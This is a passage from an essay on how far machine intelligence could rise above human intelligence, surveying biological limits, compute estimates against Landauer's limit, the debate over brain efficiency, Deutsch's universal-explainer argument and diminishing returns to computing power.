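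*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues that there is no reason to suppose human intelligence is close to whatever limits exist, but equally little reason to think those limits are far beyond it. Even if Bostrom's claim is true, the most intelligent possible mind could be a tenth of a human–ape gap above us or a thousand such gaps. Estimating the distance requires other evidence, such as the physical limits on computation.

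### The case that humans are near a biological peak

Biologists can give several reasons why evolution might have had little room left to enlarge the human brain. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) reports that the brain is roughly 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest. According to the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995, our ancestors offset this energy use with a smaller gut, which was possible because they ate richer food. If energy use per gram stayed the same, doubling the brain would raise the body's resting energy needs by about a fifth. A larger head would also make human birth, which is already hard, more dangerous.

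There may be limits inside the brain too. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* asks whether any intelligence made of neurons, human or animal, has approached a hard limit on how much information it can process. The largest animals offer some indirect evidence that a bigger brain eventually stops being useful. A blue whale's brain is less than 0.01% of its body weight, so it could carry a far bigger one with little extra burden, yet whales have not evolved one. But whales have no hands or fire and may have little use for more intelligence, whereas an animal that makes tools could still benefit from it.

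Miles makes the boldest case, based on cooperation rather than energy or anatomy. He describes two limits on intelligence. The lower one comes from group life and keeps intelligence low in almost every species. Cleverer primates are better at cheating one another, and since cheating is harder to get away with in a small group, their groups tend to be smaller. Baboons live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, while chimpanzee and bonobo groups rarely exceed a hundred.

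Miles argues that humans broke through it when their brains became complex enough for shared concepts. People could then cooperate in thousands, bound by culture instead of kinship. But he thinks natural selection no longer had anything to act on, so intelligence stopped rising. He concludes that no species anywhere will ever evolve to be smarter than humans, and that intelligent aliens would have an average IQ of around 100.

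The premise is much stronger than the evidence for it. Natural selection acts wherever inherited differences affect how many children survive, including among people who live in states. For instance, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread in several herding populations after farming began. It is also unclear why every species should stop at the same level. If the breakthrough is a sudden jump, as Miles believes, some species might land higher than others.

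Miles and Bostrom both think that biological intelligence more or less stopped rising once culture took over. Miles calls the stopping point the highest level that nature can reach, while Bostrom calls it the lowest level from which a civilization can start. Both could be right, because a process may stop for lack of time or pressure even though higher levels remain possible. Miles only claims that humans are the smartest beings the universe can produce *naturally*.

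### Whether such limits would bind a machine

Most of these limits are specific to animals. A computer doesn't have to fit through a birth canal, and its owners can draw more power from the grid without a trade-off between brain and gut size. Carlsmith's list of the brain's constraints includes its cell count, energy supply, signal speed and frequency, memory and the reliability of its parts. Engineers face different limits on all of these, and they can spend money to relax them. Miles's upper limit wouldn't hold for AI either, because it depends on natural selection no longer favouring intelligence, while AI companies deliberately select for it. Miles worries instead that advanced AI would lack compassion.

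Other human limits might also apply to machines. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* cites Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships, based on the relation between brain size and group size in primates. Intelligence may have comparable limits that arise from complexity rather than biology. There is little support for this possibility yet, because a limit that follows from the size of primate brains gives no clear reason to expect one in machines.

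A more serious suggestion, made by the essay's author in the discussion of *How Smart Are Humans?*, is that the brain's methods might already be close to the best possible for most mental tasks. Learning from data and planning are computational problems, and some such problems are provably hard for any method. If the brain's methods are that good, a machine could still beat people by using more memory, data and speed, but it couldn't gain much from better methods.

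One commenter replied that evolution had no time to optimize people for science, mathematics or programming because these activities are so new. As an example of how badly people do at them, he described a useful neural network component that researchers published in 2000, ignored for about a decade and then rediscovered. The author answered that a mistake can look obvious in hindsight and still be hard to avoid, because any mind searching a vast amount of material must skim most of it. A very advanced AI would presumably miss things too.

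## How much room physics and engineering leave above the human brain

Besides using better methods, a machine could surpass the brain by using far more hardware than fits in a skull. One published estimate is that effective compute could grow by 23 to 32 orders of magnitude. Critics dispute how much of this growth engineers could ever achieve, and nobody knows how much it would increase intelligence.

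### What digital minds can do that brains can't

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which increase with computing power. Most make minds faster or more numerous, and only two might improve the quality of their thinking.

| Advantage | What it allows | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books within seconds, as today's language models do | A faster mind |
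| Processing speed | Running steps sooner, or more of them side by side | A faster mind |
| Working memory and memorization | Holding and recalling far more than a person can | Possibly a better mind |
| Moving between machines | Switching to a newer computer, perhaps without stopping | A faster and longer-lived mind |
| Exact copying | Duplicating, pausing and restoring a system with all its memories | More minds |
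| Sharing learned experience | Learning from what other copies have done | Better-informed collectives, possibly a better mind |

Working memory is the clearest example of a human mental ability that could be improved. People can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, so a mathematician reading a long proof has to rely on notes and take earlier steps as settled. A system that held the whole proof in mind might notice a connection between two distant steps that no human reader would consider together. But paper and computers already extend human memory, and it is unclear how much a larger working memory would add.

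Shared experience could also improve individuals. When identical copies of a neural network learn separately, each computes small adjustments to its connections, and developers can average these adjustments so that every copy benefits from the experience of all. A person who remembered a thousand careers would know things that a thousand people with one career each might never work out. Genewein and colleagues caution that a learner watching someone else act can miss information it needs. A recording of a surgeon, for instance, may not show why she cut where she did.

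Developers could also combine these advantages by training one copy on many lifetimes of simulated experience, duplicating the resulting specialist as often as they needed, and later pausing the duplicates without losing anything. Genewein and colleagues think the culture of such machines could eventually evolve much faster than human culture, because people have to compress what they know into speech and writing, which other people then have to interpret.

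Digital minds have drawbacks too. Analog hardware, which computes with continuously varying signals as the brain partly does, might use less energy for the same work. The report also discusses Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep models and abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information. He thinks a machine without that limit may never need to compress what it learns, and so may not become good at abstraction. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions at least in part, though they aren't sure this is enough.

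### Forethought's estimate of the room for software

How far these advantages could go depends on how much effective compute physics allows. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate this in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They call it a "rough research note" and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods. They consider growth from better software, better chips and more chips. They set aside regulation and other human obstacles, and note that progress could slow long before it reached a physical limit.

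The software estimate starts from the computation in a human lifetime of learning. Davidson and colleagues put it at 10²⁴ FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A brain that did the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach this total in about 32 years. They compare this with a hypothetical future model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, a projection they made in early 2025 by assuming that training computation would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

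The hypothetical model uses 10⁵ times as much computation as the person. If the two end up about equally capable, software could improve by five orders of magnitude just by learning as efficiently as a brain. If the model ends up far more capable, some of the extra computation would have produced the extra ability, and five orders of magnitude would be an overestimate. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is rough.

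The brain's side of the comparison is also uncertain. A commenter on the post *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* points out that Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power are estimates of the FLOP a computer would need to model the brain well enough to match its performance, not of how much computation the brain itself performs.

Davidson and colleagues then argue that software could become more efficient than the brain. People get little experience relative to the size of their brains and spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, whereas a machine could learn from more and better material. The brain's algorithms also have to work within biological constraints, and evolution found them by blind search. The large differences in ability among people are further evidence that the typical brain can be improved on. Davidson and colleagues think these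 factors could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

These are the figures from March 2025. The first version, released a month earlier, gave a range of 4 to 12 further orders of magnitude and so a higher midpoint of 13 for the whole estimate. In both versions, the first five orders of magnitude bring machines level with the human brain, so only the further ones lie above it.

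The second part is weaker. Davidson explained its origin in the discussion of a related paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* He had asked various people how learning could become more efficient than the brain's and how large they guessed the gains would be, then had others review their answers. He called the results "especially speculative" and accepted that a much wider range would be fair. The true figure could therefore be below 4 or well above 10.

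### Landauer's limit and the room for chips

Chips could improve by about six orders of magnitude before they reached Landauer's limit, which is the least energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information. Before the erasure, the bit could be either 0 or 1. Afterwards it has one fixed value, so the computer has fewer possible states. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states can't shrink, so the surroundings must gain some, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum is:

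energy per erased bit = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule can therefore erase at most roughly 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

To turn erasures into arithmetic, Davidson and colleagues consider an operation on two 8-bit numbers. It takes in 16 bits and gives out 8, so it loses 8 bits. They round this up to 10 to cover intermediate steps:

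3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule

Current chips manage about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, roughly three million times fewer. That is a gap of about 6.5 orders of magnitude, rounded down to 6 in the totals. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch that today's type of chip could improve only about 200-fold, or a little over two orders of magnitude. The other four orders of magnitude would need a different technology.

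A computer that never erased information would avoid the minimum energy use that Landauer's principle sets for erasure. Such a reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards. Davidson and colleagues mention reversible computing as a way past their limit, but the physicist David Wolpert said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that statistical physicists today give the idea little attention because they regard it as a non-starter.

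### Building more chips

The estimate for chip production depends on energy. Data centres use 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and 10 to 20 percent of them serve AI, so AI chips use about 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Davidson and colleagues suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy humanity captures about 3,000-fold. The combined increase is 300,000-fold, which they count as five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output would allow roughly another billionfold increase, which is nine more orders of magnitude.

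These limits are very generous. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power. Increasing that 3,000-fold would take about a third of the roughly 174,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach the Earth, even with perfectly efficient solar panels.

Multiplying the factors adds their orders of magnitude, so the total is 23 orders of magnitude (12 + 6 + 5) with energy from Earth, or 32 (12 + 6 + 14) with the whole output of the Sun.

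### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

We can use the same method to estimate how far the brain is from Landauer's limit. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second on about 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. That is somewhat better than current chips but only about 1/600,000 of the limit. Yudkowsky reached a similar figure by considering the ions that neurons pump across their membranes. He concluded that the brain's computation is "half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature".

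The engineer Jacob Cannell quotes that remark in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* and thinks it is misleading about any computer people know how to build. He argues that the brain is close to a Pareto frontier, where improving a design in one respect, such as energy use, makes it worse in another, such as size or speed. By his estimate, the brain's synapses perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second on 10 watts. A millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave less than one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) for each operation, which Cannell considers too little for ordinary hardware to work reliably.

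His reason is that a real computer has to pay much more than Landauer's minimum. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by a writer who uses the name DaemonicSigil, disputes three of the costs he adds:

- Cannell puts the energy for a reliable bit at about 1 electronvolt, some 50 times Landauer's minimum. DaemonicSigil replies that a computer needs this energy to hold the bit securely, but could in principle recover all except the minimum when it erases the bit.
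- Cannell estimates that multiplying with analog signals, as synapses do, takes about 6,000 electronvolts at 8-bit precision. DaemonicSigil answers that a digital circuit could in principle do it for less than 0.32.
- Cannell counts the energy that signals lose in the wiring. DaemonicSigil objects that moving a bit doesn't erase it, and that a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for free.

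*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes a small contest, funded by Cannell and two others, for the best technical arguments about his claims. One winner, spxtr, used the specifications of a real coaxial cable to check Cannell's figure for the energy needed to send a bit along a wire. Over 100 metres, the cable would lose about 0.05 femtojoules (million-billionths of a joule) per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell had given a theoretical minimum of about 10. This counts against a minimum that applies to every wire, but it doesn't prove that chips could do as well, because a coaxial cable is far thicker than the wires in a chip. The contest's organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

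Cannell replied that he had always meant conventional computers, which throw away a bit's energy whenever they erase the bit, and agreed that he should state this more carefully. That qualification narrows the disagreement, because DaemonicSigil is probably right about what thermodynamics permits and Cannell may still be right about what engineers can build in the next few decades.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, interviewed physicists in 2020 whose views also gave each side some support. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, noting that living things sometimes use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Wolpert thought the brain's huge energy use was reason to presume that evolution had optimized it heavily for efficiency. Both views can be true,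 because evolution could only optimize with the materials it had.

### What is left if the critics are right

Cannell's figure of 6,000 electronvolts per multiplication is about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, which would allow roughly 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Current chips could then improve about a hundredfold, close to Epoch's 200-fold estimate for chips of the current kind. On hardware, Cannell's objection therefore removes about four of the 23 orders of magnitude.

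His view of software would leave even less room above the brain. He argues that over hundreds of millions of years, evolution repeatedly produced the same general designs for neural circuits, which AI researchers have since rediscovered. He therefore thinks a vastly more efficient design is unlikely to have gone undiscovered. He also points to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go by playing against itself. It surpassed people only after playing far more games than any expert plays in a lifetime, so it was no better than the brain at learning from limited experience.

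Cannell's argument about software is weaker than his argument about hardware, and he himself calls it "softer and less quantitative". A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post objects that his evidence about software comes mainly from vision and hardly covers general reasoning. Evolution also had more time to find good methods for vision than for any other ability, so the brain could be nearly optimal at seeing and still be poor at mathematics.

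The table shows how the total changes if Cannell is right about chips, and if software can also do no better than match the brain.

| Orders of magnitude from | Davidson and colleagues | With Cannell's limit on chips | If software also only matches the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Chips | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total with energy from Earth | 23 | 19 | 12 |
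| Total with all the Sun's output | 32 | 28 | 21 |

Even the smallest total is a trillionfold increase, because limits on efficiency don't limit how many chips people can build. A machine can also be far less energy-efficient than a brain and still be worth running. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* made this point about a server that matched a person's performance but used 1,000 times as much power as the brain. It would draw about 20 kilowatts, which costs around two dollars an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains.

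Cannell answers that factories can't quickly make many times more chips, and that large clusters give less computing per dollar. These limits are a good reason to doubt that an AI could leap far beyond people within days, the scenario he mainly wants to rebut, but a much weaker reason to expect a small gap in the end. When a commenter took him to be saying that AI could never reach extreme superhuman levels, Cannell denied it. He expects mostly smooth but "crazy transformative" progress towards a singularity in about 2048.

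### Resources are not ability

These totals measure effective compute, not ability. A trillionfold increase would create no gap between an individual AI and an individual human if developers used it all to run copies of a human-level system. If they used it to train a single system, the gap might be enormous or fairly modest, depending on how ability grows with compute.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a millionfold increase might provide 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000, which leaves a factor of about 250 for making each mind better. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses this guess in an example where 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts become 30 million superintelligent ones. Each exceeds the top human expert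 by about three times as much as that expert exceeds a median one.

The paper gives its specific numbers with little confidence, but they illustrate how a large advantage in resources may produce a much smaller advantage in ability. Six orders of magnitude more resources give a lead of three expert-to-median gaps. That lead is less than a third of the human–ape gap if humans are ten such gaps above chimpanzees, but three times the human–ape gap if they are only one above.

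## The claim that humans have crossed a threshold that cannot be crossed twice

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. Chimpanzees are not. More computing power could give a machine more speed and memory than any brain, but in his view it would not give the machine a deeper kind of understanding. The gap between humans and chimpanzees therefore could not recur between machines and humans.

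In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the philosopher Magnus Vinding reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that the step from having no language or technology to having some can happen only once. This argument requires weaker assumptions than Deutsch's and rules out fewer possibilities.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch set out his reasoning in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

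1. A mind is a program, and the human brain can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory.
2. People can overcome those limits. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
3. No special hardware could make a further difference. If love or mathematical insight depended on some part of the brain, an artificial part that sent the same signals and adjusted the same chemicals would do the same job.
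4. The human program can create explanations, and a mind either has this ability or lacks it. A mind that has it can in principle explain anything explicable.
5. So a machine could never understand something that people, with the right aids, could not.

The steps about hardware draw on a basic result in computer science. The fourth step, about software, has much less support.

### Computing anything that can be computed

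In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. For example, a table can have the machine add 1 to a number in binary, which uses only the digits 0 and 1. The machine starts at the right-hand digit.

- If the digit is 1, change it to 0 and move one place left.
- If the digit is 0, or the space is blank, write 1 and stop.

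If the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary, the machine changes the last two digits to 0 and the one before them to 1. The result is 1100, or twelve.

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules, and different tables let it do different jobs, such as multiplying numbers or sorting lists. Turing showed that one machine, called a universal machine, could do the work of all the others by reading another machine's table from the tape and carrying it out. An ordinary computer is also universal, if we ignore its limited memory, and so is a person with a pencil and unlimited paper. Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that Turing's machines can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can. Deutsch extended this to physics, arguing that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. If he is right, a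 person could in principle work through by hand any program that an AI or an alien could run.

This counts against the idea that a superintelligence could do something beyond computation. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) quotes with approval Damien Sullivan, who thought it almost incoherent to expect this of an AI built on the assumption that thought is computation.

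No real brain is fully universal, because that would require unlimited memory. Deutsch accepts that limits of memory and speed can put a problem out of reach. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With twenty cities, there are about 60 million billion possible trips. A person who checked one a second would need almost two billion years, while a computer that checked a billion a second would need about two years. With thirty cities, even the computer would need some ten thousand times the age of the universe. Mathematicians know much quicker methods than checking every trip, but the example shows how speed can determine which problems a mind can solve at all.

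### Explaining anything that can be explained

A person can run a program without understanding it. Someone who had never heard of binary could follow the two rules above and turn 1011 into 1100 without knowing that they had added anything. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. With enough paper and a few billion years, a person might carry out a superintelligence's program and write down its conclusions without understanding any of them.

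Deep Dish's *Book Review*, a mostly sympathetic blog post, explains that Deutsch treats universal computation as only the first of two ingredients. A hacked Game Boy can run any program, but it does not write poetry because it lacks the second ingredient, the ability to come up with new explanations. That ability has to come from software.

Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. So on his view, apes have roughly the right hardware and still can't learn physics. The argument about hardware therefore can't show that humans can understand everything, because human software might have limits, just as ape software does.

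Deutsch argues that human thought has an unlimited range partly by comparing it with number systems, according to *Book Review*, an online summary of his book. The ancient Greek system could not represent numbers above a certain size. The Hindu-Arabic numerals in use today can represent any whole number with only ten symbols, because a symbol's value depends on its position, so no future system could write a whole number that they can't. Deutsch thinks human thought made a similar jump from a limited range to an unlimited one.

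But the ten digits are universal only for whole numbers. Without further signs they can't represent a half or minus three, and someone who knew only whole numbers might never notice that anything was missing. Human explanation could also be universal only within a range of subjects that we mistake for everything. Deutsch could reply that people did notice the gap in their numbers and invented new signs, just as universal explainers would, but that shows only that people can overcome the limits they notice.

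Patel asks instead whether creativity might come in degrees. A cat may climb onto a countertop and jump at a door handle to open the door without having seen another animal do it. If this is a limited form of creativity, the human form might be limited too. Deutsch answers that the cat isn't being creative, because its genes supply a very sophisticated program that works in places no cat has seen before, just as a wolf's lets it chase a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest. He thinks telling a scary story about a wolf takes far less sophisticated programming than being a wolf, but only the storyteller creates something.

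It is hard to tell who is right because, as Deutsch admits, nobody knows how creativity works. Deep Dish objects that his followers can dismiss any achievement by an AI, from an original sonnet to the solution of a new mathematical problem, as not *real* creativity. Until someone proposes an independent test, we can't check whether creativity is all or nothing, or even which machines have it.

### People who master very different amounts

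If all humans are universal explainers, it is odd that they differ so much in what they master. Patel cites a literacy survey in which, by his figures, 21 to 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level and could not do tasks such as totaling a bank deposit slip. He asks whether these people could have invented quantum computing.

Deutsch says yes, in principle. Brain damage can stop someone from learning, but he thinks a problem affecting 24 percent of people must lie in their software, meaning the ideas and interests they have acquired. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin, but never enough to go through the process of learning it. When Deutsch's relatives were forced to migrate a couple of generations ago, they quickly learned languages they had never meant to speak.

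The percentage doesn't prove his point. Height depends heavily on genes, and a quarter of people are shorter than the other three quarters without having anything wrong with them. Hardware could likewise vary across the whole population. Patel adds that identical twins raised in different families have similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch replies that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait the twins share, and that this treatment might explain the similar IQs. This is possible, but he can't say what the trait is. Even Deep Dish regards the research on intelligence as the biggest challenge to Deutsch's view.

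Even if Deutsch is right, there is almost no limit on how large the gap between a superintelligence and humans could be in practice. On his view, Deutsch, the inventor of quantum computing, and an adult who can't total a deposit slip are equals in principle, even though that adult will probably never understand his work. A superintelligence could be just as far ahead of Deutsch and still count as his equal in principle.

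### Aided and unaided minds

Deutsch's second step relies on people improving their own speed and memory, and Patel doubts that this would be easy. Even if it were, the improved person may not still be the one we wanted to compare with the machine.

Someone who stores results in a notebook still does the thinking, but a program that finds a proof and reports that the theorem is true does the thinking for its user, who may understand no more than before. A brain implant might be different, because the extra memory could become part of the person's own thought. That person might follow everything a superintelligence worked out, but a gap would remain between the two of them and everyone without an implant. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the humans to the technology of 2010.

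Unlimited improvement would also close the gap between humans and apes, since Deutsch thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind. He could object that the ape needs a new program, while a person needs only more memory and speed. But more memory and speed would be enough for a person only if the human program is already universal, which is the claim in dispute.

### Truths that may be beyond human minds

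The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* supports this view, arguing that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes, and that physicists accepted quantum mechanics because it works, even though most can't make sense of it.

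The example of quantum mechanics is weaker than it looks, because people discovered the theory, built lasers with it and still argue about what it means, whereas a chimpanzee can't even be puzzled by it. The point about natural selection is better, but it shows only that human understanding might have limits, since we can also do things we didn't evolve to do, such as play chess.

Deutsch replies that believing in limits to what humans can understand is like believing in gods, because anyone can declare anything to be beyond us. This goes too far, since quantum theory isn't supernatural just because chimpanzees can't understand it, and neither would a theory be that we couldn't understand.

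Deutsch made a better argument to Patel, that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why. Mathematicians have done this for undecidable propositions, which a given set of axioms can neither prove nor disprove. He doesn't think even these would stop us from understanding nature. If the laws of physics included a function that nobody could evaluate, physicists would make fewer predictions, but they could still call it f(x) and study its properties. He also admits that his view is a philosophical theory that no experiment could prove wrong.

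The philosopher Colin McGinn tried to give such an explanation in 1989. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory, and he argues that human minds are closed to the theory of how brains produce consciousness. We know our experiences by introspection and neurons by observation, and neither method reveals what the other does. McGinn thinks neither could ever give us the concept that connects experiences to neurons, although he considers the connection itself an ordinary part of nature.

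McGinn's argument is open to doubt, because physicists have formed many concepts of things nobody can observe. He answers that they do so by analogy with what they can observe, but quantum states resemble very little that anyone has seen.

If McGinn is right, a machine that formed concepts differently might understand consciousness even though no human could, and extra memory wouldn't help us catch up. Deutsch rules out such a gap. It might still be much narrower than the gap between humans and apes, since chimpanzees can't understand any science, while the subjects McGinn considers closed to humans are consciousness and a few other old philosophical problems.

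### Vinding's steps from zero to one

Vinding argues that two differences between modern humans and chimpanzees are steps from zero to one, and his argument doesn't require humans to be able to understand everything. The first is symbolic language, which lets people represent complex ideas and develop them into sciences. The second is cumulative technology. Many animals use sticks and stones, but only humans keep improving on their ancestors' inventions. Humanity now harvests hundreds of quintillions of joules of energy a year, while a chimpanzee gets energy only from its food.

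Later advances can extend these steps but not repeat them. For example, astronomers already predict the motions of the planets so accurately that a superintelligence could only slightly improve their forecasts. Biologists have gone from no theory of evolution to a detailed one, and Vinding doubts that further refinements could match that change. He also thinks the steps were as much cultural as biological. Early humans could presumably have learned modern science, but they had no one to teach them, so most of the change came long after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

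He is clearly right about the planets, but in medicine, where doctors still can't cure most cases of dementia, most of the progress may be yet to come. The first step also isn't always the most important. The Wright brothers' first powered flight, in 1903, covered about 37 metres. Nobody can invent powered flight again, but merely quantitative improvements since then have let people cross oceans in a few hours.

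The second part of Vinding's argument is about whether people could understand minds greater than their own. He quotes Hanson's answer to the claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson argues that goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly and already have several sciences of mind. Hanson had said much the same about ants in 1998. He thought that these sciences let us imagine a whole "zoo of possible minds" and work out when each would be useful. He expected the details to be very hard to predict, but saw no reason to think that the important concepts were out of reach. He admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him.

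The writer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, gives the example of a Matrioshka brain, a computer built around a star to use all its energy. Physics limits how much it could compute and how fast several such computers could exchange signals. For example, the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so by Landauer's limit a Matrioshka brain around it could erase at most about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second at room temperature. Evolutionary theory also suggests that the programs inside would compete for resources.

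We can't learn from that figure what the machine would be thinking. In an email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney argued that people might predict some of what far greater minds will do without coming close to understanding them, much as insects do with us. A butterfly has an inborn model of the world in which people are large animals to avoid, and the model is often right because some people do try to catch butterflies. Fleas and cockroaches have models good enough to let them thrive in our homes. Insects can predict the few aspects of human behaviour that matter to them, but they miss everything else.

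Naam can explain why a machine nobody has built would obey certain limits. His knowledge is much richer than a butterfly's, which is a good reason to reject the comparison with insects. But he could understand the machine's limits without being able to follow its reasoning, just as someone can know how much a library holds and how it is organised without being able to follow the books.

### Whether there could be another such step

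A transition that can happen only once may still be followed by others. Human language is only one of the eight major transitions on John Maynard Smith's list, and sexual reproduction is an earlier one. Before language existed, someone could have argued correctly that sexual reproduction could never begin again, but this would not have shown that nothing equally important could follow.

Machines' ability to copy what they have learned directly into one another might be another step from zero to one, since people can't do this at all. In the debate among Finney and colleagues, Sullivan gave a reason to doubt that it would be such a step. Companies and markets already combine the knowledge of huge numbers of people through language, writing and prices. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a company can build one. He thought direct links between minds would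 transform individual lives, but groups would do much the same as before, only more efficiently.

Copying can reasonably be described as new, if we compare it with teaching, or as an improvement, if we count both as ways of passing on knowledge. Vinding's argument gives no way to choose between these descriptions, so it can't rule out a further step. Deutsch's argument does rule one out if humans can already explain everything, as he claims, because they would then have no further kind of understanding to gain.

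### A gap in speed and scale

Even if people could understand any single idea a machine had, they might never understand all of them. Suppose a machine thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, and learning a result takes a tenth as long as discovering it. Every year the machine produces a thousand years' worth of human thought, which would take one person a hundred years to learn. After a decade, that person would still have 990 years of study left. A hundred people could keep up by dividing the work between them, but each would know only a small part of it.

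Deutsch's book, as quoted in *Book Review*, concludes that humans and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense". This is true only if speed is unimportant. Someone with a fatal disease has reason to care whether a cure takes one year or a thousand to find, even if doctors could understand the cure either way.

Speed could also improve the machine's theories. Deutsch believes nobody ever reaches a final truth. The physicist Howard Barnum (2012), in his review *The Beginning of Infinity*, quotes Deutsch's remark that we "advance from misconception to ever better misconception". A machine that corrected its mistakes a thousand times as fast as we do could soon have much better theories than ours. We could eventually learn these theories, but by then the machine would probably have replaced them.

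In his 1993 essay *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge thought speed could make an enormous difference. People can try out ideas in their heads far faster than natural selection can try them out in living animals. Vinge argued that machines able to run such simulations much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He expected that developments people had thought might take a million years would happen in the next century.

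In the debate among Finney and colleagues, Hanson questioned how much depends on speed. He pointed out that progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years without human brains getting any faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the previous century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that the world might still have had too little computing power to make a noticeable difference. Hanson's first point shows that progress can accelerate without faster minds. His second is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the computers of 1998 could speed up a researcher's calculations but couldn't do the research.

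## The claim that extra brainpower brings diminishing returns

Machines may be able to keep improving long after they pass humans, but with each improvement costing more than the last. The precise version of this claim is that ability rises with the logarithm of an input such as neurons or effective compute:

ability = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(input)

Here *a* is the ability that one unit of input provides, and *b* is the ability that each tenfold increase in input adds. Multiplying the input by *k* adds *b* × log₁₀ *k*, no matter how much input there was to begin with. Tripling the input therefore always adds the same amount of ability, even though tripling a large input requires adding more than tripling a small one.

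The table's unit of input is one human brain. Each step is a tripling because humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

| Triplings above a human | Total input, in human brains | Extra input for the latest tripling | Orders of magnitude above a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 27 | 18 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 4,374 | 3.8 |
| 21 | 10.5 billion | 7 billion | 10.0 |
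| 25 | 847 billion | 565 billion | 11.9 |

If returns are logarithmic, the twenty-fifth tripling adds exactly as much ability as the first, though it costs about 280 billion times as much.

### Returns to computing power

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that exponential growth in computing power has brought linear gains in performance at best. He relies on a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that results in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling improved roughly linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

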